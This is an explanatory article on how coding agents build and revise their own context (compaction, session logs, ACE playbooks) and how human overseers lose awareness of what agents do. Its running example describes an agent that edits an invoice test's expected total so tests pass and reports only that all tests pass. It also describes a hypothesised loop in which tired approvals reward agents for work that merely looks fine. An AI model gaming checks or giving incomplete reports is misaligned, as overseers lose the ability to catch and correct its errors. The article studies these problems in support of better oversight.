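# Agentic context engineering and human awareness of what autonomous AI agents do

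## Agents, oversight and situation awareness

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes many steps towards a goal without a person specifying each one. Companies use agents to write and repair code, search the web and draft reports. What an agent does next depends on its context, which is all the text and other input the model can read when it produces that step. Agents increasingly choose, shorten and store this material themselves, which is called agentic context engineering, while the people accountable for their work see less of each step. Those people still have the job of human oversight, which means monitoring, approving, correcting or stopping what an automated system does. Whether they can do it depends on what they know about the agent's situation. Psychologists and engineers began studying this problem in cockpits and control rooms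 decades before language models existed.

### An hour with a coding agent

Suppose a developer at an online shop has a failing test, a short program that refunds three discounted items and checks the total. The total comes out one cent too high. She asks a coding agent to fix it and goes to a meeting.

The software around the model assembles the first context from standing instructions, notes about the project and her request. The model reads this and produces a tool call, which is structured text that specifies a tool and what to do with it, here a command to run the failing test. The software runs the command and adds the error message to the context. The model reads the whole context again and produces the next tool call, which opens the file that calculates refunds. Then it edits the file and runs the test again. The loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of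 a tool call, reaches a limit on time or money, or is stopped by someone.

The first edit fails. The agent traces the stray cent to a rounding function that the invoice code also uses, and changes the function. Now the refund test passes but an invoice test fails, so the agent changes the total that the invoice test expects. When the developer comes back an hour after her request, the agent correctly reports, in two sentences, that the refund bug is gone and all tests pass.

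The changed invoice total is in the trace, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results, but it is not in the two sentences. It may no longer be in the agent's context either, because a model can read only a limited amount at once (its context window, measured in word fragments called tokens), and on a long job older material has to be dropped.

### In, on and after the loop

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person must decide or approve something, and the developer could have allowed less of it. She could have stayed in the loop, with the agent waiting for her approval before every step. At one step every twenty seconds, that makes 180 requests in the hour, and people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them. Or she could have stayed on the loop, watching the steps and ready to interrupt. The agent then carries on unless she acts, so a step she misses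 goes ahead as if she had approved it. Instead, she reviewed the work after the loop had ended. That gives her time, and she can usually discard a bad change to software, though a payment or an email is harder to take back.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses can become training data. The user of an agent now has all three roles, in addition to whatever task she wanted the agent to do.

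Older research on automation defines being out of the loop differently. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count people as out of the loop once they lose direct, real-time control of a process, even if their whole task is to accept or reject what a computer does. By that standard, a developer who approves all 180 steps is out of the loop. She can veto a step, but she lacks the knowledge that comes from doing the work, which is mostly what the older research is about.

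### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a finer scale, which ranks agents by the role left to the user. The refund job would look quite different at each level:

| Level and role | How the work divides | The refund job |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on request | She hunts for the stray cent; the agent explains a function or completes a line |
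| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both work; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | She settles the rounding rule; the agent finds every place that uses it |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences; the user steers by message | The agent asks how invoices and refunds ought to round |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only for blockers, credentials and consequential actions | The agent asks for a yes before it changes the shared function |
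| 5. Observer | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch | She finds the job done |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlled undersea machines, and adopts the five roles for its own ratings. The same label can mean different things in different scales. The scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes in a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, uses "consultant" for an AI that acts only when a human calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the word for a user who is consulted while the agent leads.

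They mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that a more capable model does not force the choice. They illustrate this by describing one imaginary agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 3, the agent may ask the user what the report should be like. At level 4, it has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which in practice depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator could run unattended all day, even though it has less agency than one with dozens of tools that asks before each action.

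Feng and colleagues' scale defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A level 4 agent may therefore seek approval from a second agent and run without any person knowing what it does. The scale also describes the controls a user has, but not what she understands when she uses them. Mitchell and colleagues criticize formal accounts of the user's changing role in general for the same omission. They argue that an approver who takes the job seriously has to judge each request as an expert would, keep track of the agent's plan and remember what it has already done, and that current interfaces do little to help.

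### Situation awareness

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this understanding situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future.

For the developer, perception is noticing that a line in the invoice test has changed. Comprehension is understanding that the test used to check the old rounding and now checks the new one, so "all tests pass" is weaker evidence than it was before the change. Projection is realising that after the next billing run some invoices will differ by a cent from the accounting system, and that somebody will have to find out why. She can easily reach the first level and miss the others, since she may see the changed line in a long list and think nothing of it. A screen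 that shows her more lines improves her chances only of perception.

Researchers can measure situation awareness without asking people how aware they feel. In the technique Kaber and Endsley used, the simulation freezes at random moments and the operator answers questions about what is on the display, what it means and what will happen next.

Engineers also apply the phrase "situational awareness" to machines. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) makes it one layer of a humanoid robot's cognition. Here, a language-model agent is "aware" of a fact if the fact is in its context and the agent uses it in its next steps. The term implies nothing about consciousness. For example, an agent is aware of a rule against changing the totals in invoice tests if the project notes containing the rule are in its context and its edits follow the rule. The agent can lack this awareness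 because the notes have dropped out of its context, or because they are there but don't affect its output.

### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of how people lose touch with an automated process. It begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, and also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. The irony is that as the system becomes more advanced, the operator's contribution may become more crucial, while the operator gets less of the practice needed to make it.

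Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may take over with a beginner's skill, at a time when the process is misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in at once doesn't have that time. Operators can't stay aware of the state just by watching, either. Citing vigilance studies from around 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

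A more basic problem is that a person, however hard she tries, cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules when it makes decisions faster than she can and weighs more factors. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should settle the matter. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". One remedy in the paper is to have the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

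A coding agent is easier to oversee than a chemical plant in one important respect, because the developer can stop it safely. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. Most of the other problems Bainbridge describes also apply to coding agents. The developer returning from her meeting has not had half an hour to get a feel for the work. She also faces what Bainbridge calls camouflage, where automatic control compensates for a fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot was unaware of the engine trouble until the autopilot itself failed, and the jet fell almost to the surface of the Pacific before it recovered. When the agent changed the invoice total, it removed the only signal that would have alerted the developer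 to the change in her invoices.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch an automated process instead of doing the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reaches conclusions from stored knowledge, took over some of the work and then failed. The amount of control left to the human operator varied. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept made a large difference. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, summarise the study as showing that people with less automation stayed involved in the decisions, remained more aware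 and were better able to do the task by hand.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who works out a route builds a mental picture of the area, while someone who reviews a program's route builds a poorer one or none. If Endsley and Kiris are right, telling overseers to pay more attention will not help much.

Later experiments complicate the advice to automate less. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, at ten levels of automation, with control reverting to the students at random for a minute at a time. The students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people recovered from failures better when they had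 helped carry out the task, and worse when the system let them queue up targets well in advance. But awareness was higher at some of the more automated levels, where workload was lower. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a study of the same question, describes the earlier evidence for a middle level of automation as "somewhat mixed". The finding about recovery seems better supported than any claim that awareness falls steadily as automation rises.

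As long as automation works, people can perform better with it while knowing less about what is happening, so good results can hide a loss of awareness. Willems and Heiney ran simulations with sixteen professional air traffic controllers and found that more automation lowered situation awareness overall, though the pattern varied from measure to measure. Where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated the controllers higher with more automation.

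People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. She also describes a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the autopilot improved their awareness, and 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Developers' reports that they are well aware of what their agents do are therefore weak evidence that they are.

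### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. Unlike the out-of-the-loop problem, it can affect someone who is present, alert and fully competent. Willems and Heiney, drawing on work by Mosier and Skitka, describe how it might affect an air traffic controller who uses a decision aid as a shortcut. The controller accepts the aid's output without deeper analysis, and discounts conflicting information or overlooks other important facts. The order in which people consider information contributes a lot to this bias. According to Endsley, people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and only then gather information to agree or disagree with it, so they don't form their own judgement to compare with the machine's.

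A level 4 agent that picks a format and asks for approval gives its user this kind of anchor. So does the message the developer reads after her meeting. She already believes the bug is gone when she opens the list of changes, and she reads it to confirm that. If she had first spent two minutes writing down which files a fix for a refund bug should touch, the invoice test would have stood out.

None of the studies from the 1980s and 1990s involved a machine that compiles its own working notes or can explain in fluent English what it has just done. Such an agent may hold far more information about the situation in its context than any autopilot did, and its trace may record every step for anyone with the time to read it. The older research raises, but cannot settle, the question of whether the people responsible for an agent know less about the situation when the agent's context holds more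 of it, and whether design can prevent that.

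## How an agent's context is built and revised

The coding agent in the refund job changed an invoice total and then reported only that the bug was gone and all tests passed. Both the edit and the report depended on what the model could read at each step, and for most of that hour no person was choosing what that was. Choosing what a model reads is called context engineering, whether a person or an agent does it. *Context Engineering* (2026), a methods paper for practitioners, traces the term to June 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named it the core skill in serious applications of language models. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, described it as providing "all the context for the task to be plausibly solvable". Until then most people had talked about prompt engineering, the wording of instructions for a model. In an agent, those instructions soon become a small part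 of what the model reads, because every tool call adds more text.

### Why the window has to be managed

Files, error messages and search results pile up in an agent's context, and performance starts to fall before they fill the window. Anthropic, which sells agents, describes this "context rot" in its September 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, which says that a model recalls facts in its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. The problem is not limited to Anthropic's models. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) cites work by Nelson Liu and colleagues, who found that models can do worse when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long input.

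Anthropic gives two explanations for why models perform worse as their context grows. Language models relate every token to every other token, so a context of $n$ tokens contains $n^2$ pairs, and doubling its length quadruples the number. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones, so models are trained less on connections that span a whole context. The decline is gradual, and a model with a nearly full context window may still work well but miss occasional details.

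Anthropic therefore advises developers to find the smallest set of informative tokens that will produce the behaviour they want. That set may still be long, since an agent can't follow a rule it hasn't been given.

### Retrieval, compaction, notes and sub-agents

Anthropic's guide describes several ways to keep the window small, such as loading information only when the agent needs it. The agent keeps short references, such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and uses its tools to retrieve what they point to. Many earlier systems instead searched a collection of documents before the model began and pasted in whatever looked similar to the request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines the two approaches by loading a file of project instructions at the start, then searching for other files by name or content as it works.

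Retrieval on demand is slower, and an agent can waste space in its context window on searches that find nothing useful. The agent also depends on clues to find what it needs. In the refund job, the error message leads to the refund code, which leads to the rounding function. If a page of accounting rules elsewhere in the project forbids changes to invoice totals, the agent will probably not open it unless a file name or a comment leads there.

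When the context window is filling up, compaction has the model summarise the history so far, and the agent continues in a fresh window that starts with the summary. Claude Code's summary is meant to keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent also gets the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a detail may turn out to matter only after the summary has dropped it. It advises engineers to test their summarising prompt on long, complicated traces, first making sure that it captures everything relevant and then trimming what is unnecessary. A milder form of compaction deletes only the raw output of old tool calls.

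An agent can also write notes to a file outside the window and read them back later. In Anthropic's example, a Claude model playing the video game Pokémon kept tallies over thousands of steps, mapped the regions it had explored and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents. After each reset of its window, it read the notes and carried on. But Bousetouane points out that an agent's memory can also retain incorrect or even malicious information.

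Finally, an agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which starts with a clean context window. The sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens, but it usually returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent then has roughly as much information about the sub-agent's work as the developer has about the lead agent's.

Anthropic presents all this as working practice. Its guide gives no figures for how often compaction loses something that matters.

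### A log that outlasts the window

By April 2026 Anthropic was giving more weight to the information these techniques lose. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its hosted service for long-running agents, says that the standard techniques all involve irreversible decisions about what to keep, and that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. The service therefore stores the full history separately from the context window.

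Managed Agents splits an agent into three parts. The session is an append-only log, so software can add events but cannot alter old ones. The harness is the program that runs the loop, calls the model and passes on its tool calls. The sandbox is the environment where the agent runs code and edits files. Earlier agents often kept all three in one container (a sealed-off software environment). Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that if the container failed, the whole run was lost. In Managed Agents, a new harness can load the log and resume from the last event.

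During compaction, the harness can remove messages from the model's window without deleting them from the session log. The getEvents() function fetches any stretch of logged events by position, so an agent can reread what led up to a particular moment or check earlier events before it acts. The harness may shorten or rearrange the events before the model sees them.

*Scaling Managed Agents* also warns that context techniques go out of date. Anthropic's engineers had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they added resets that gave it a fresh window. When they used the same harness with the later Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were "dead weight". Techniques that compensate for one model's weakness therefore need to be retested on the next model.

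*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT, provides evidence from outside Anthropic that a complete record helps. It describes JAZ, a simple agent framework in which the agent's entire history is an object that its own code can search. When the context window fills up, the agent passes the rest of the job to a successor, along with a reference to the history. The researchers tested JAZ on StuLife, a sequence of 1,284 tasks that simulates a student's academic year. Of the 939 graded tasks, 207 depend on information from more than 50 tasks earlier. With the small model GPT-5.4 nano, JAZ passed 73% of those 207. Letta, an established memory system with a search tool, passed 62% to 67% at three to six times the cost. Agents that had to copy out any information they passed on passed 39%, and agents with no memory between tasks passed 25%.

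The answer to one exam question was in a lecture 291 tasks earlier. In a typical JAZ run, the agent had handed over to a successor 65 times by then. It searched the history for the names in the question, found the lectures and answered correctly on the next turn. The copying agents failed this question in all twelve runs. Each had been told in its prompt to pass on the user's instructions word for word, but after several handovers the instructions to keep a history and to search it before exams had disappeared or become badly garbled. In nearly every run, the agents eventually stopped keeping a history.

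Li and colleagues tested their own system, with one model in one simulated world, so the exact margins may not hold elsewhere. The loss of the instructions is the more worrying result for anyone relying on a rule given at the start of a long job. Telling an agent to pass the rule on to its successor is evidently less safe than storing the original where every successor can read it.

Even a complete log helps an agent only if it looks there. If compaction has removed all mention of the invoice test from the context window, the refund agent has little reason to fetch the events that record the test.

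### ACE: a playbook that the agent writes

The techniques so far mostly help an agent get through one job. ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, carries lessons from one job to the next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, developed it at Stanford University, UC Berkeley and the AI company SambaNova. (The system in *ACE* (2026) is a different one, the Adaptive Context Elasticizer.)

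ACE leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, as they are. All the learning goes into a playbook, a list of short entries that the model reads before each task. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds on ACE, writes the update as

$$P_{t+1} = \text{Apply}(P_t, \Delta_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \phi_t$$

where $P_t$ is the playbook after $t$ tasks, $\Delta_t$ is a small set of edits and $\phi$ stands for the weights.

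Three roles produce the edits, and one model can play all of them:

- The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context.
- The Reflector reads the Generator's trace and any feedback, such as error messages, test results or the correct answer. It works out what went wrong and why, and marks the playbook entries as helpful, harmful or neutral.
- The Curator compares the Reflector's findings with the playbook and writes only what is missing. Its prompt offers a single operation, which is to add an entry.

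Each entry has an identifier, a short text, and separate counts of how often the Reflector has marked it helpful and harmful. The text may be a strategy, a fact about a tool or a common mistake. Ordinary code, not a language model, assigns the identifier, appends the entry and updates the counts.

The software also removes duplicate entries. It converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two entries as duplicates if their embeddings are similar enough. It can remove duplicates after every update or wait until the playbook outgrows the context window.

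### One lesson through the cycle

Suppose the online shop uses ACE and runs a nightly check that compares its invoices with its accounting system. The morning after the refund job, the check fails because some invoices are off by a cent.

The Reflector gets the agent's trace, the playbook and the failed check. It concludes that the invoice test was right and that the agent should have fixed the rounding in the refund code, not in the function that refunds and invoices share. The Curator finds nothing about this in the playbook, so it writes an addition: "Refunds and invoices share a rounding function. Fix refund errors in the refund code. Do not change an expected invoice total to make a test pass." The software adds it as rule-00042, with both counts at zero.

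A week later another developer asks for a fix to gift-card refunds. The Generator reads the playbook, lists rule-00042 among the entries it used and leaves the shared function alone. This time the tests and the nightly check both pass, so the Reflector marks the entry helpful and the code raises its helpful count to one. After a third job the Curator adds "Never edit invoice totals when fixing refunds." The new entry's embedding is similar to that of rule-00042, so the software keeps only one of them.

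Then the tax rules change, and invoice totals have to change too. An agent that follows rule-00042 leaves the old totals in the tests, the job fails, and the Reflector marks the rule as harmful. The Curator can add an exception but cannot edit or delete the rule itself, although a developer who opens the playbook can delete it in a few seconds.

### Context collapse

A model that rewrites its notes after each task can lose most of what it has recorded. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, worked this way. Zhang and colleagues ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and music. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

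Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They report one case and don't say how often it happens, but a second experiment suggests that rewriting hurts performance in general. On AppWorld's easier tasks, the agent averaged 53.3 without ACE and 70.3 with it. When ACE rewrote the playbook instead of adding to it, the agent averaged only 56.9, losing most of that gain.

Small additions don't prevent every loss of detail. *Combee* (2026) reports that when ACE's Curator receives many reflections at once, it tends to keep generic advice, even though it is prompted to write specific, useful entries. The old entries survive, but the details of the new lessons never reach the playbook. According to *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), the playbook also grows quickly because the released version of ACE only appends entries and doesn't prune them effectively. The experiments in that paper capped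 the playbook at 100 entries.

### How much the playbook helps

In the original 2025 results, which used the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4. The average combines scores for individual tasks and whole scenarios, on an easier and a harder set. This was the offline version, in which the agent builds its playbook on training tasks and doesn't change it during the test. GEPA, which searches for better instructions, reached 46.4 with the same model. ACE still reached 57.2 when the Reflector never saw a correct solution, because whether code runs or crashes is itself feedback.

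ACE could lower a model's score when the feedback was poorer. On FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial reports, the model scored 70.7% by itself and 67.3% when it updated its playbook during the test without seeing correct answers. Under the same conditions, its score on a second financial test, Formula, rose from 67.5% to 78.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute a playbook when there is no reliable way to tell whether an answer was right.

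The shop would have had this problem without its nightly check. The only feedback on the refund job would have been passing tests, so the Reflector might well have counted the job as a success. The Curator could then have saved the opposite lesson: "If an invoice test fails after a rounding fix, update the expected total." Every later job that followed this advice would also have passed its tests, raising the entry's helpful count each time.

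Zhang and colleagues also sabotaged the Reflector by instructing it to produce harmful reflections at set intervals. On FiNER, sabotage at every step reduced accuracy to 66.7%, below the unaided model's 70.7%. With sabotage at every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% for ACE without sabotage. They take this as a sign of robustness, which is fair as far as accuracy goes. But someone who judges the system by its scores could see a clear improvement over the unaided model while one in five reflections was deliberately harmful.

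Later tests with newer models found smaller and less consistent gains. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested ACE and four other self-improvement methods on six benchmarks without giving them correct answers. ACE improved scores by an average of 2.28 points across three models when it kept a separate playbook for each benchmark, but scores fell by 1.26 points when it used a single playbook for a shuffled mixture of all six. Results also depended on the model. With separate playbooks, ACE raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on AppWorld from 41.2 to 47.5 but lowered GPT-5.4's from 44.6 to 39.1. These individual figures are rough because each benchmark contributed only 50 tasks and GPT-5.4's score varied by several points with the order of the tasks.

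Yan and colleagues attribute ACE's drop on mixed tasks to the model reading a playbook of lessons from every domain, whatever the task. Methods that retrieve only the relevant lessons all did better on the mixture than on separate benchmarks, with A-Mem gaining 2.22 points. *RIZZ* (2026) addresses this problem by keeping separate playbooks for particular kinds of task, for families of tasks and for all tasks. It requires evidence from several kinds of task before applying a lesson widely.

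These results bear on a disagreement about how much a context should hold. Anthropic recommends the smallest set of informative tokens, while Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. The results on shuffled tasks suggest that the models are not very good at picking out those parts. Detail seems to help when it concerns the task, so the choice of entries matters more than the length of the playbook.

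Li and colleagues' AppWorld results raise the question of how much ACE adds to an already well-built agent. Their basic agent, which did not learn between tasks, completed 67.5% of the harder tasks, while the benchmark's official version completed 48.2% with the same model. Adding ACE to their agent raised its score to between 70% and 75%, depending on the amount of training. JAZ reached 74% and cost about $21 a run, compared with $31 to $116 for ACE.

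JAZ let a stronger model, GPT-5.4, decide how many tasks to try at once, which failed traces to read and how to rewrite the prompt for the agents doing the tasks. In five of six runs, GPT-5.4 also wrote new tools for those agents. It did not have to record each lesson as a separate entry with an identifier and a history, as ACE's fixed format requires. ACE's format costs more to run, but it gives a person entries to inspect.

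### Scoring a context

If agents rewrite their own contexts, it would be useful to know whether a context is any good before an agent acts on it. Bousetouane proposed a way to measure this in July 2026. The method gives a context a mark out of ten on each of seven criteria and averages them:

- clarity of the agent's role
- coverage of guardrails, such as refusals and restricted actions
- consistency of the instructions
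- quality of the tool descriptions
- sufficiency of the evidence supplied, called grounding
- separation of trusted instructions from untrusted text
- efficient use of tokens

Several language models act as jurors and must reach a consensus. They score the agent's behaviour separately from its context, and the context score does not count towards the behaviour score.

Bousetouane tested the method on agents for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent worked with one of three contexts. The poor one had a vague role, weak tool descriptions and little evidence. The structured one repaired these faults. The hardened one added refusal rules, thresholds for escalation and confirmation before risky actions. There were 300 evaluations of 25 turns each, with the following averages:

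| Context | Context quality | Overall behaviour | Safety | Critical failures per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.37 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Structured | 8.08 | 5.49 | 4.95 | 1.33 |
| Hardened | 8.68 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 1.56 |

The structured context cut critical failures by about two thirds. The hardened context scored higher for quality, but the agents behaved slightly worse with it, even on safety. Bousetouane suggests that the extra rules made the agents more cautious and less able to finish borderline tasks. The differences are small and the study gives no margins of error, so the safer conclusion is that the extra rules brought no visible benefit.

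Individual criteria also correlated with the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The strongest correlation was 0.63, between grounding and resistance to making things up, and the weakest was 0.40, between clarity of role and success at the task. Each criterion therefore accounts for between 16% and 40% of the variation in its matching behaviour.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The structured context beat the poor one on all seven criteria at once, so almost any criterion would correlate with almost any kind of good behaviour. The study reports only the pairs Bousetouane expected to be linked, so readers can't tell whether grounding predicts made-up claims any better than, say, tool descriptions do. Language models judged both the contexts and the behaviour, and Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which makes the scoring tool. The study still gives good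 reason to think that a badly prepared context makes a capable model much less reliable, but it tested contexts prepared for the experiment, not playbooks that agents had revised over months of work.

### Who writes the context

When the refund job begins, people have written nearly everything in the agent's context, including the standing instructions, the project notes and the request. An hour later, the context is mostly files the agent chose to open, results of commands it wrote and perhaps its own summary of the earlier steps. With ACE, the agent also starts its next job with lessons a model drew from this one.

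ACE's cycle does not require a person to approve entries or even see them, but a person can do both because the entries are in plain language. Zhang and colleagues mention that experts could remove information that is wrong, out of date, or legally required to be erased for privacy. Removing it would be far harder if it were spread across the model's weights.

An 18,282-token playbook is nearly 14,000 words long, at about three quarters of a word per token, and takes about an hour to read. The additions are much easier to follow, since each is usually a sentence or two with its own identifier. ACE doesn't include a human review of these additions, but its format would let a team check them as it checks changes to its code, before the next agent reads them.

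The counts would be a poor substitute for reading the entries, because they come from the Reflector, which relies on the same feedback as the rest of the system. If the shop's only feedback were its tests, the advice to update invoice totals could have one of the highest helpful counts in the playbook. A developer looking for entries marked harmful would miss it unless she read the advice and knew that the invoices must match the accounts.

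## The case for designing agents around the overseer

A developer can catch bad advice in an agent's playbook only if she opens the playbook, understands what the advice would do to the accounts and still knows enough about invoices to object. Mitchell and colleagues argue that all oversight needs attention, understanding and skill, and that supervising agents weakens all three, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They conclude that the developers who build agents and the organisations that deploy them should take supporting the overseer as seriously as improving the agent.

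### What overseers need

Most of the burden now falls on users. Chat products tell people to double-check answers, and agents stop to ask for permission, but neither gives users much help in deciding.

Mitchell and colleagues base their argument about attention on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. Routine decisions call for fast judgement, and people don't easily switch to slow reasoning mid-task. Someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands will probably only glance at the fifty-first, even if it deletes a database.

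Users have trouble understanding what an agent is doing because they see its plan, reasoning and tool calls in whatever order and wording the system produces, and must work out for themselves how these bear on what they care about. The refund agent reported in its summary that the tests passed, but the developer needed to know whether any invoice would change.

Skill fades more slowly, as people stop doing the work they are supposed to judge. Mitchell and colleagues base this largely on evidence from other uses of AI, such as colonoscopy and essay writing.

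For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed its work afterwards. According to Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that study, some also took shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, or by assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

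The interviews suggest that adapting to agents does not always improve oversight. One of these shortcuts, trusting the tests, is itself an adaptation, and it would have hidden the problem in the refund job. This matters for the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up, but this is a guess, since nobody has followed overseers for long enough to check it.

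### How tired approvals could shape the agent

Mitchell and colleagues also propose a feedback loop through which weak oversight could make the agents themselves worse:

1. An agent produces more plans and results than its user can check, and after many requests she is tired.
2. She begins to approve quickly, accepting any rationale that reads fluently.
3. The agent's developer counts her approvals as successes when it evaluates the agent or trains the next version.
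4. Training makes the kinds of output that won approval more common, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
5. Users find the new version easier to approve and harder to judge, so they scrutinise it less.

This can happen without anyone intending it. It is a case of reward hacking, where training raises a score without producing what the score was meant to measure.

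A little algebra shows why tiredness matters. Suppose a reviewer properly checks a share $s$ of requests, and approves those only if the work is correct. She approves the rest whenever they look fine. If $c$ is the share of work that is correct and $e$ is the share that looks fine, her approval rate is

$$A = s\,c + (1-s)\,e$$

Suppose an overseer checks 80% of an agent's requests and approves the rest if they look fine. A ten-point rise in the share of work that is correct then raises her approval rate by eight points, while a ten-point rise in the share that looks fine raises it by two. If she checks only 20%, the effects are two and eight points, so training on her approvals mainly rewards the agent for making its work look fine.

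The loop could even run without training. If an agent with an ACE playbook took approval as its feedback, it would record whatever a tired reviewer let through as a lesson and apply it in the next job.

All this is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and cite research on parts of it, such as people's preference for models that flatter them, but they give no example of an agent that has completed it. To test it, researchers would need to know which approvals went into training, how long each reviewer had been working, and whether the approved work was correct. Most of this data belongs to the companies. If the hypothesis is right, approvals late in a session should predict correctness less well than early ones. A fresh reviewer should also miss more mistakes from a model trained on late approvals than from one trained on early approvals. A rising approval rate would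 be weak evidence by itself, because it would also rise if agents were improving.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the expectation that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Training on human preferences can't achieve this, they say, if the people giving the preferences are no longer paying attention. They add that companies are replacing human feedback with feedback from AI, which leaves people less able to correct the models. However, approvals from tired people also do less damage if they count for less in training.

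### Stating a view first

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. One group, strategic friction, makes the user think before she can go on, for example by having her record her own view before she sees the agent's. This is meant to keep her from anchoring on the agent's answer, and it gives her a record to compare with the outcome later.

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions of the task, people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to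 wait 30 seconds for the advice, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first, which they could then revise. Each person did two versions, and for some people one of the two had no AI.

The results for picking the ingredient to remove were as follows:

| | Advice at once | Advice with friction | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
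| Correct over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

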